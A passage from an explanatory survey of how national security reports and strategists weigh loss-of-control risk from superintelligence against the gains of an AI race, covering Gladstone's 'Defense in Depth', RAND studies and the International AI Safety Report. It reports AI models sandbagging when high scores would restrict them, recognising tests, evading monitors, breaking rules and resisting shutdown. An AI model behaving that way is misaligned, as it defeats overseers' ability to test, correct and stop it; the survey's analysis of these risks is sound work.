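# Loss-of-control risk in national security reports and deterrence proposals for superintelligence

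## The strategic dilemma and the terms used to describe it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but since about 2024 security analysts, most of them American, have argued over what a government should do if it comes within reach. One reason to hurry is that a rival that gets there first may gain a lead no other state can reverse. But whoever builds superintelligence may also lose control of it, which is a reason to wait or never build it. A government can race, sabotage rivals who race, hold back on its own, or try to get everyone to hold back. Which option looks sensible depends mostly on how likely one thinks each danger is, and the people who advise governments disagree about both.

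Estimates of when AI will outperform humans at nearly all tasks have fallen quickly in recent years, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts gave even odds that this would happen by 2047. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published by the news site Defense One in November 2026, reported that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

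### Superintelligence, AGI and decisive advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is more capable still, perhaps as far ahead of humans as humans are of fieldmice, a comparison used by Rendall and colleagues. Authors do not always distinguish the two terms. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, written by Mitre and Predd for the research organization RAND, uses "AGI" for both human-level and superhuman cognition, so an "AGI race" in one document can mean the same thing as a "superintelligence race" in another.

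A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines a military version of the idea and finds that it requires two conditions. The jump in capability must be sudden, because a slow one would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. It must also undermine nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons does not have to obey anyone. The paper focuses on superintelligence rather than AGI because a state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, and the country that invented it would not necessarily benefit most.

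Whether any AI could meet both conditions is an open question. Some analysts worry that an AI could locate an adversary's submarines and mobile launchers, or run a missile defense that stops every missile. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon responds that states could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. RAND's strategy paper of September 2026 lists the feasibility of a decisive advantage as one of five main uncertainties, according to a summary by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*).

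### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot reliably correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a narrower definition, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a much broader one, which applies once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the concept "poorly defined to date", and the loosest reading includes a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails.

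*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and starts from control itself, which it defines as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control comes in degrees, one group can keep it while another loses it, and people have been losing some of it for a long time. This may well be the better general theory, but it risks equivocation in the strategic debate. The dilemma concerns severe loss of control, and small failures, which are common, are weak evidence that a state could permanently lose control of a superintelligence.

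It also mostly concerns what the safety report calls active loss of control, where a system behaves in ways that undermine oversight. In the passive form, people hand over so many decisions, out of trust or because competitors are doing the same, that their control weakens. An arms race could plausibly produce both forms.

Loss of control differs from both misuse and ordinary accidents. If a terrorist asks a system to design a pathogen and it complies, the system is still under human control, but the person controlling it intends harm. In an ordinary accident, a system might act on outdated information, but its operators notice, switch it off and repair it. According to the safety report, severe loss of control requires all three of the following conditions: the system has capabilities that could defeat oversight, it has a propensity to use them that way, and its deployment gives it the opportunity.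 Misuse and loss of control can overlap, since someone could deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control.

A well-run national project could use guards, secrecy and export controls to keep a dangerous system out of the wrong hands, but these measures do little about a system that its rightful owner cannot stop.

### Why the builder is in danger too

Much of the military value of a superintelligence would come from its ability to act on its own, whereas a nuclear weapon does nothing until somebody launches it. Katzke and Futerman build their argument on this difference. Those who favor racing assume that a superintelligence could overwhelm the armed forces of a superpower. A system that powerful could also overwhelm the armed forces of the state that built it, if that state lost control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats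 loss of control as a "public cost" that falls on both the developer and its rival.

Katzke and Futerman add that the assumption behind racing implies that loss of control would be more likely as well as more severe. A decisive lead requires very fast improvement, which leaves little time to work out how to control the result. The claim about severity nearly follows from the definition of a decisive advantage, but the claim about likelihood also assumes that a country could not pull ahead slowly. They argue that rivals would see a slow lead building and would steal the research or attack the project before it succeeded. That seems plausible, but it is a prediction about how states behave rather than a deduction.

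### Why some researchers expect control to be hard

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until its behavior scores well, rather than by programming its goals directly, and what it has learned to pursue is largely hidden. The score may be a poor measure of what the developers intended. In one experiment that the safety report describes, human feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct without making the answers more correct. A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the score is a good measure. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

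The worry is that a highly capable system with a slightly wrong goal could come to resist its operators without any hostility toward them, because gaining resources and avoiding being switched off help with almost any goal. Rendall and colleagues think it is a fallacy to assume that people could then simply switch it off, since a superintelligence would have reason to prevent this and could copy itself elsewhere or persuade someone to leave it on.

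A government deciding whether to connect an AI system to anything important can test it first, but testing helps only if the system's behavior in the test predicts its behavior elsewhere. The safety report finds that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after reading that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. Training against such behavior reduces but does not eliminate it, and can teach a model to produce outputs that the monitor fails to catch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore asks for arrangements that would let outside testers detect and neutralize a model's awareness that it is being tested.

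The speed of AI progress could also make control harder. AI systems already do much of the engineering behind new AI systems, and if each generation helps build a better one, progress could keep accelerating, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Methods that control today's systems might not work on systems many times more capable, and the people responsible would have very little time to invent new ones. Katzke and Futerman expect a race to make this worse by shifting money and researchers from control to capability.

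Experts disagree about how serious the risk of losing control is. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, takes the bleakest position. It predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. The safety report, published in February 2026, found early signs of the relevant capabilities in existing systems, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. It also noted that some experts consider the severe scenarios implausible, either because they think AI will never have the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behavior. In October, Rendall and colleagues cited investigations, published that August, of AI agents that had knowingly broken rules meant to constrain them. This strengthens the evidence of risk somewhat, but the systems involved were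 well short of superintelligence.

### The view that AI will spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They compare it with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but remained tools. They offer the comparison as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They expect AI to diffuse slowly because firms and public bodies change slowly, which would give institutions decades to adapt. In slides on the same thesis, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products and adopting them, and stresses the large gap between a capable model and a useful product.

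Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb shocks and recover. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay critical of their view, they argue that drastic measures that presuppose an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal. The critic replies that gradual effects do not make a technology normal, and draws the hawkish conclusion that the West must keep control of AI's direction because AI is not normal. Rejecting Narayanan and Kapoor's view therefore does not by itself give a government reason to hold back.

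Their argument, if it is right, removes most of the reason to race along with most of the reason to fear the result. Slow diffusion gives rivals time to keep up, and Katzke and Futerman themselves accept that no decisive advantage would follow from gradual progress. A strategist who cites slow diffusion to dismiss loss of control, and sudden supremacy to justify a crash program, is relying on two incompatible forecasts. (One can consistently believe that superintelligence will arrive suddenly and obey its makers, but that view needs its own argument.)

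The diffusion argument looks weakest when applied to AI companies. A company that uses its own models to build the next ones does not have to wait for hospitals and ministries, which may take decades to reorganize around a new tool.

### Military utility

The military utility of a weapon is the advantage a state expects from it after counting its costs and its dangers to the user. A simple formula shows how loss of control enters. Let *B* be the benefit of a superintelligence that stays under control, *C* the harm to the builder if it does not, and *p* the probability of losing control. The expected utility is

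(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *C*

and it is positive only when *p* is smaller than *B* / (*B* + *C*). If the harm is as large as the benefit, the state gains on average at any risk below 50 percent. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the limit drops to about 9 percent. Two advisers can therefore agree on the odds of losing control and still disagree about building the thing, because one of them counts human extinction as a much larger loss than defeat by a rival. Roussel and colleagues allow for this by letting *C* exceed the value of a safe victory. They also observe that states act on the cost they perceive, which may differ from the real one.

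The formula leaves out the rival, and a state may want a weapon with negative utility if somebody else would otherwise have it. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers a Chinese superintelligence equally disastrous whether or not China controls it. A government that cares only about national survival would then build, accepting a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to avoid a 20 percent one.

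### Two senses of "self-defeating"

Critics of racing often call it self-defeating, which can mean two things. A race is collectively self-defeating when all states do worse if they all race than if they all hold back. It is individually self-defeating when a state does worse by racing than by holding back, whatever the others do.

The table shows payoffs to one state facing one rival, and higher numbers are better. Katzke and Futerman supply the numbers for the trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. Each of the other rows changes one number for illustration.

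| Situation | Both hold back | State races alone | State holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Individually self-defeating race | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Racing is collectively self-defeating in every row, since 1 is less than 10. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state should race whatever the other does. In the trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, and race if it does not. The bottom row is the only one in which a state should hold back whatever its rival does. The subtitle of *The Manhattan Trap* includes the phrase "self-defeating", but the trust dilemma the paper describes supports only the claim that racing is collectively self-defeating.

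The collective claim requires evidence that a general race carries a much higher risk of shared disaster than general restraint. The individual claim also requires evidence that joining a race already under way leaves a state worse off than staying out. That could be true if a second competitor pushes the first to cut corners on safety, or if a rival's victory would be bearable. Someone who accepts only the collective claim has reason to seek an agreement and ways to verify it, while accepting the individual claim is a reason to stop alone.

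### Main documents

- February 2024: Harris, Harris and Beall of the firm Gladstone AI completed *Defense in Depth*, a report on AI risk commissioned by the US State Department.
- November 2024: The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire AGI.
- December 2024: Katzke and Futerman published *The Manhattan Trap*.
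- March 2025: Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which introduced mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence by threat of sabotage.
- March 2025: Mitre of RAND presented *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* to a Senate subcommittee.
- April 2025: Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*.
- September 2025: Kreps, Brundage and colleagues contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND essay collection.
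- February 2026: Bengio's group published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
- March 2026: Predd, Baker and colleagues published *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* at RAND.
- May 2026: Roussel and colleagues published *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*
- 2026: Root published *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a game-theoretic study for RAND.
- 2026: Frelinger and Mueller published *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also at RAND.
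- September 2026: RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*.
- October 2026: Rendall and colleagues published *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

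## Government-commissioned assessments based on expert judgment

There are no accident statistics on losing control of a superintelligence, so a government that wants to know how likely this is can ask people who work on AI. The US State Department paid for such an assessment in 2022, and the result was *Defense in Depth*, by Harris and colleagues at the firm Gladstone AI. RAND and an international group of scientists have since studied many of the same questions, though not always for a government.

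### The State Department's commission

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone, started briefing US officials about AI risk in 2021. Officials tended to agree that the risks were significant but say that another team was responsible for them, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* (2024). The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which also deals with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, eventually took an interest. In October 2022, after further briefings, it invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract, delivered the report in February 2024 and published it on March 11.

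The term "government-commissioned" is therefore accurate, but it can suggest more official backing than the report had. The contractor spent about a year persuading officials that the subject mattered before any of them ordered a report. A notice on the first page states that the authors are responsible for the contents and that their views do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. A department official repeated this to CNN, according to *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* (Egan, 2024). The White House responded by praising President Biden's existing executive order on AI.

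The authors also had interests of their own. Gladstone, then a company of four people, sold technical briefings on AI to government, and parts of its plan call for heavy spending on educating officials about AI. Mark Beall, the third author, had left the firm by the day the report came out, when he launched a political action committee for AI safety. These interests don't make the report's arguments wrong, but they do mean that the commission is evidence that one bureau was curious about the subject and little evidence of what the US government believed.

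The research took thirteen months and drew on conversations with more than 200 people. They included officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, staff of cloud providers and AI safety organizations, security specialists, and formal and informal contacts at the leading AI companies, so only some of them could have seen unreleased systems.

### Two classes of risk

Harris and colleagues divide catastrophic AI risk into weaponization and loss of control. In weaponization, people use AI to design or carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or to direct swarms of robots. Loss of control happens when a system becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". Harris and colleagues attribute this to a failure of alignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

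Harris and colleagues begin their argument for taking loss of control seriously with what AI companies say they are trying to build. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all declared that they aim for or expect AGI, which Harris and colleagues define as AI that outperforms humans in every economically and strategically relevant domain. This is closer to superintelligence than to the human-level AGI that many other authors mean. Such a system could make long-term plans that work in the real world, and would be likely to stop people from turning it off, for the reasons that Rendall and colleagues give. Harris and colleagues conclude that these systems may be uncontrollable if developers build them with current techniques, and could act against people by default.

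The assessment cites a 2019 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved that in a broad class of simplified environments, the best strategy for most goals involves gaining power and keeping options open. The proof supports the logic of the assessment's argument, but it does not establish that a trained neural network will follow such a strategy. The assessment acknowledges that the degree of risk is uncertain and that it has to rely on theory because there is no direct evidence either way.

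They then argue that competition makes the danger worse. The company that reaches AGI first may collect most of the profits, which gives every company an immediate reason to increase capability and a much weaker one to spend on safety. Testing may not catch the problem, because a developer who knows the questions in advance can adjust a model to pass. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (2024) reports that they cite a person with direct knowledge of one company who believed the company was gaming its tests this way.

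The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, agrees with most of this but thinks it understates the problem. He argues that even if every system did what its developers intended, competing people would still choose to hand over power to AIs and to build AIs that seek it. Omitting this passive form of loss of control seems a real gap, since the report attributes so many other problems to competition.

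### Caps, licenses and a new agency

Harris and colleagues propose that the executive branch start with measures for the next one to three years: an observatory to track advanced AI, an interagency task force, interim safeguards for developers, and export controls on chips and other inputs for AI development. At the same time, the government would train its own staff, write contingency plans and fund technical safety research. Congress would later create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to make rules and issue licenses, and would set out criminal and civil liability for AI harms. Finally, the United States would try to put the same safeguards into international law and set up an international agency to verify them.

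The plan's central measure, the "breakout timeline", comes from arms control, its sponsor's field, where it means the time a state would need to make enough material for a bomb. In the plan, it means the time an actor would need to train a system equal to the state of the art from scratch. In one worked example, regulators try to keep that time at 18 months, under worst-case assumptions, for a model equivalent to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

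The regulator would control training mainly by limiting compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A company would need government permission to train and deploy a model above one compute threshold, and training above a higher threshold would be illegal. The report also recommends that the government consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with jail as a possible penalty. The regulator would have emergency powers to suspend licenses and, in the extreme case, halt development generally. Companies could sue for damages if the halt turned out to be unjustified.

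Mowshowitz liked the structure but objected to the numbers. The table compares the thresholds he found in the report with the ones he would accept.

| Level of control | Gladstone's example (operations) | Mowshowitz's alternative (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 2: lighter duties | 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
| Tier 3: strict controls, including protection of the weights | 10²⁴ | Probably 10²⁶ |
| Tier 4: no training allowed | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ at the lowest |

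One estimate put GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which would place it in the forbidden tier a year after its release. Mowshowitz thought this would mean moving the industry back from where it already was, and he saw no politically feasible way to do that. Edouard Harris replied that all the figures only illustrated how to calculate a consistent set of thresholds, and that the authors were not recommending any of them because any specific number might be out of date within months. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said that people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway, and that authors should choose examples they would be willing to see adopted. He seems right, since the cap made the headlines even though TIME had labeled it an example.

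Greg Allen, an AI policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw large training runs without some outside shock. Policy at the time used compute thresholds to trigger reporting duties, and Allen saw no sign of a move to prohibition. He also doubted that a US ban on publishing weights would achieve much if developers moved to Europe. Edouard Harris called open source "overall massively positive" and said that the authors had looked hard for an alternative to recommending the ban, but nobody can recall a model after its weights are public, and users can strip out its safeguards cheaply.

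Harris and colleagues also note that a fixed compute cap gets weaker every year, because better algorithms allow developers to get the same capability from less compute. They suggest that the regulator could explore blocking the publication of research that improves efficiency, but concede that this might harm the US industry and prove unworkable. They also admit that regulation could do harm if AI develops more slowly than they expect.

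### Loss of control against competitiveness

According to Mowshowitz's account of the relevant chapter, Harris and colleagues give three answers to the concern that such a plan would let others take the lead in AI. First, the rules would affect only the few companies at the frontier and leave most American AI work alone. Second, some loss of speed is worth accepting where the fastest way to innovate is to impose catastrophic risks on everyone else. Third, stricter security would help the United States on balance, because rivals could no longer steal what American companies had developed.

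The point about theft is the strongest of these because it does not depend on any view about superintelligence, so hawks and safety researchers can both support better security. In a summary that Mowshowitz quotes, Edouard Harris wrote that staff at one company had a running joke that their security was so poor they were doing more for America's adversaries in AI than the adversaries were doing for themselves. If the joke is even partly true, speeding up the American program without improving its security would also speed up China's.

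A government that forbids its own companies to train AI above the cap, while a rival carries on, gives up some strategic advantage to reduce the risk of losing control. *Defense in Depth* warns that overregulation could strengthen foreign chip industries and that countries may race to build their own AI, and it proposes an international agreement as the remedy. Mowshowitz asks why China would sign it, and finds no account of what China would be offered or what would happen if it refused. The report therefore weighs loss-of-control risk against commercial competitiveness, but considers strategic advantage only where it aligns with reducing that risk. The harder case, where the two conflict, came up in Gladstone's 2025 report on a possible crash program.

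### The poll of laboratory staff

The most quoted numbers in *Defense in Depth* come from a December 2023 poll in which Gladstone asked researchers at leading AI companies how likely an AI disaster was during 2024. Edouard Harris said Gladstone polled "a handful" of researchers, and their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. Egan reported that Gladstone described the estimates as informal and probably subject to significant bias.

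It is not entirely clear what the respondents were estimating. In Egan's account, Gladstone asked for the chance that an AI incident could lead to "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. In Edouard Harris's summary, the question was whether the world would "end up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during that year. The world could get onto such a path in 2024 and reach the catastrophe in 2035, so a person could consistently give a high answer to Harris's version and a low one to Egan's. Mowshowitz noted that an AI-driven influence campaign that decided an election might also count, since the outcome of an election has global and irreversible effects. He took "catastrophic" in the sense that Anthropic then used, at least a thousand deaths or $200 billion in damage, and put his own estimate near the bottom of the 4 to 20 percent range. He would have found that range absurdly high for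 human extinction in a single year.

Only a handful of people responded, so each end of the range may be one person's opinion, and the range does not show whether the others clustered near 4 or near 20. Gladstone also found its contacts partly through people who came forward with worries. Jeremie Harris told TIME that the project had served as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their employers would avoid catastrophe. That role was useful, but it probably made the sample more worried than researchers as a whole.

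The year 2024 ended without any known AI incident of the kind Egan describes. This is weak evidence against the estimates. If someone had started the year giving even odds to two views, one putting the risk for 2024 at 20 percent and the other at 0.1 percent, an uneventful year would have had a probability of 80 percent under the first view and 99.9 percent under the second. Their credence in the higher estimate should therefore fall from 50 percent to about 44 percent. If the higher estimate were 4 percent, their credence in it should fall only to about 49 percent. If the question was about being on a path to catastrophe, an uneventful year does not test the estimates.

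The poll does establish that some people with inside knowledge privately held fears that their employers were not expressing in public. This was more informative in early 2024, when staff who spoke to Gladstone expected to lose their influence if they went public, than it is now. In September 2026 Fortune (2026) reported on an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned with a public warning, and two current employees publicly confirmed some of Coxon's claims. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work and wrote that staff "really do earnestly believe" AI could cause death on a vast scale. Named witnesses are stronger evidence than anonymous ones, and they make it hard to argue that Gladstone invented the fears it reported. But their statements are still evidence of what people believe, and a company that presents itself as the most worried about AI will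 attract worried employees.

### How far the interviews can carry the argument

The interviews have the same weakness as the poll, on a larger scale. *Avoiding extinction* (2024), GZERO Media's interview with Jeremie Harris, describes Gladstone as asking people in and around AI about the risks that keep them up at night. If that description is fair, the method was bound to produce frightening answers.

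One respondent said that their company expected to build an AGI soon but lacked the containment to stop it from escaping. Another account described a company that tested newly enhanced autonomous agents without monitoring or controls, although its staff did not understand the agents' abilities well. Edouard Harris told TIME that people at the frontier of AI compared their work to Russian roulette, in which each safe pull of the trigger encourages the next.

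Mowshowitz counted three such statements about the lack of countermeasures among some 200 people interviewed. A skeptic may assume that they came from the three most worried people Gladstone could find, each describing their worst fear. Mowshowitz asked for more systematic evidence, such as the share of staff at each company who considered it unprepared. He thought that without this, *Defense in Depth* gave an informed skeptic no reason to change their mind, though he found its picture of the companies broadly correct. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, was kinder in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), where he found "a lot of hype" alongside many real threats.

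The report's defense is that the best-informed people could not speak openly. This explains the anonymity but not the absence of a count, since a researcher can report that 40 of 60 anonymous employees agreed with a statement without exposing any of them. Edouard Harris also wrote that he and his coauthors had looked for reasons to change their minds and found the opposite. That may be true, but a reader cannot check it from a selection of quotations.

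### RAND's three assessments

RAND, which has advised the US government on strategy since the early Cold War, published three relevant assessments in 2024 and 2025, only one of which was commissioned by a government.

The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (RAND (2024)) followed from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in 2022. Pielke explains in *Global Existential Risks* that the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) requested the assessment from a research center that RAND operates for the department. It covers six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, abrupt climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each, the researchers describe what causes the risk, whether it is likely to change over the next decade and, "where feasible", how likely and how harmful it is.

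Expert judgment matters a great deal for AI because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency. Astronomers, by comparison, can count asteroids, and geologists can date eruptions. The format also leaves out the strategic question of what a country might gain from a hazard. That omission is reasonable for supervolcanoes, but much less so for a technology that governments are paying to develop. An official could read the whole assessment without learning whether the risk from AI is worth taking.

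Mitre and Predd come closer to the strategic question in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). They wrote it for RAND's own initiative on the geopolitics of AGI, without a government client, though Mitre presented the argument to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that March. The five problems are wonder weapons (a sudden decisive military capability), broader shifts in national power, nonexperts gaining the ability to make weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities with agency (which covers loss of control), and instability between states.

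Mitre illustrated how quickly the issue could arise by asking what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. Such a model could upset the balance between offense and defense in cyberspace. A government might want the model for that reason, or might mainly want to keep others from getting it.

The paper's main contribution is its claim that progress on one of the problems can make another worse, a point Mitre stressed again in a talk that June. A state that hurries to secure a wonder weapon gives its rivals cause for alarm and leaves its engineers less time to work on control. If it slows down to keep artificial agents under control, it may allow a rival to get the weapon. The paper therefore considers loss of control and strategic advantage together, which *Defense in Depth* mostly does not. But it does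 not say how much of one risk a government should accept to reduce the other, and its method, careful reasoning by two analysts, could not really produce a number. RAND's later work approaches the trade-off through crisis exercises and commentary on MAIM, the proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage.

The remaining study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was also RAND's own research. Michael Vermeer and colleagues examined whether an AI could kill every human through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate alteration of the climate. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), a Scientific American article about the study, Vermeer argues that this would be harder than most people suppose. A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of eight billion people would still leave about 800,000 alive, scattered over the planet. An AI would therefore have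 to want extinction, pursue it competently over a long period and keep people from stopping it.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objects that this is the wrong way to approach the problem. The Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on such risks, argues that people would probably not regain control once they had lost it, so the AI would have no deadline for causing extinction. It could order some people to make weapons under a false pretext, then use the weapons against everyone else, or it could set one part of the population against another. Many past genocides needed only political control and simple tools.

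This reply succeeds if the loss of control is complete and permanent. Vermeer's argument is stronger when an AI is still fighting for control, because people who notice a slow catastrophe can respond to it. The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. Their disagreement matters less to a strategist than it seems, because a state that has permanently lost control of its territory to a machine has been totally defeated even if all its citizens survive. In the formula for military utility, the study is a reason to set *C*, the harm if control fails, somewhat below extinction. The study does not address *p*, the probability of losing control, or weigh either *C* or *p* against the benefits of winning a race.

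### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to an official scientific view. It grew out of the AI safety summit Britain hosted in November 2023, and the British government provides its secretariat. The second edition, published on February 3, 2026, combines the work of more than 100 experts from 30 countries, according to The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026).

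Its method differs sharply from Gladstone's. The writers review published research and report where specialists disagree, without relying on private conversations or a poll, so a government can check the sources for each claim. However, the public literature runs months behind what the companies see internally, and a process with so many participants will tend toward statements that most of them can accept.

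The International AI Safety Report classifies loss of control as a malfunction, alongside reliability failures and separate from misuse, and gives no single probability for it. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not weigh loss of control against strategic advantage. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may choose a useless or harmful measure, while one that waits for proof may act too late. A state in an AI race faces a similar choice, but how long it can wait also depends on its rival.

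Two other recent documents illustrate how official discussion avoids the trade-off between racing and holding back. In September 2025, two nonprofits, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, brought policymakers to a forum in the US Capitol. The federation's resulting report, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), looks for "no-regrets" actions against misuse, proliferation and loss of control, which would be worthwhile whichever forecast proves right. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. This is sensible advice for an official who does not know whom to believe, but a government cannot race and hold back at the same time, and it will regret its choice if it badly misjudges the odds.

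Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that the varying definitions of loss of control matter more now that the term appears in a California statute, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Two advisers with the same expectations about AI may give different estimates because they define the term differently.

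### What expert elicitation can and cannot supply

Asking experts for probabilities, which researchers call expert elicitation, is often the only way to quantify the risk of an event that has never happened. It requires experts to give a specific estimate where they might otherwise write "significant risk", and with a good sample it shows how widely their opinions vary. People inside AI companies may also have seen evidence that outsiders have not.

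A better poll than Gladstone's is possible. The survey of 2,778 researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite for their timelines recruited people who had published in leading AI venues in the previous year, so it did not depend on volunteers with a grievance. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the organizers sent most questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents so they could ask more questions without biasing the sample for any of them. For questions about timing, they randomly assigned respondents to give either probabilities for fixed years or years for fixed probabilities, so differences between the groups show how much the wording affects the answer.

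The wording of a survey question greatly affects experts' estimates of AI risk. In one survey, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. A different random group was asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI, and their median was 10 percent. This is inconsistent, because the outcome cannot be more likely through loss of control than through AI in general. The most likely explanation is that mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to imagine, and that many respondents had no settled number in mind. Experience building AI also does not make someone good at forecasting it, particularly where the answer depends on governments and markets.

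In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, published *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The paper describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all specialists in the field, gave a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptical group, mainly "superforecasters" with excellent records on questions such as elections and wars, gave 0.12 percent. The two groups discussed their disagreement and worked together to find near-term events that would change their minds, but neither moved much toward the other.

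It is hard to say which group a government should trust. The specialists know the technology, but may have entered the field because it frightened them. The superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve within a year or two, for which it is usually right to assume that things will go on as before. The two groups were much closer when asked whether AI would have severe effects on humanity, such as a major fall in population, within the next thousand years. The specialists' median estimate was 40 percent and the superforecasters' was 30 percent. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon and how completely things could go wrong, which matters greatly to a state deciding what to do this decade.

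The two groups' estimates give very different thresholds in the formula for military utility. At the worried group's 20 percent chance of disaster, a state should refuse to build if the harm would be more than four times the benefit. At the skeptics' 0.12 percent, the harm would have to be more than about 830 times the benefit. A defense minister who considers the harm of national extinction to be a hundred times the benefit of avoiding defeat would hold back under the first estimate and build under the second.

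Even this calculation overstates the usefulness of the estimates, because they don't measure quite what a government needs to know. The FRI figures cover any AI catastrophe by 2100, whoever causes it. A president deciding whether to race needs to know the risk if the United States races and the risk if it does not. Suppose those risks are 20 and 18 percent, because China would build the system anyway and be equally likely to lose control. Racing then adds little danger, and the case for it may well succeed. If they are 20 and 5 percent, racing quadruples the danger. An expert who expects a race could report 20 percent in either case. Pollsters could ask for both figures directly, but the answers depend on how China would act and whether AI systems can be controlled, and experts on one would have to guess about the other.

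## Proposals for a crash program

A crash program is a high-priority, government-funded effort to reach a technology before rivals do. Harris and colleagues at Gladstone had focused on the danger of AI and said little about what a country might gain by accepting it. Supporters of a crash program have usually emphasized that gain, or what the United States would lose if China arrived first. The most official of them left out the danger of losing control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the Harris brothers, in a second Gladstone report, tried to address both the potential gain and the danger.

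### How AGI entered the official case

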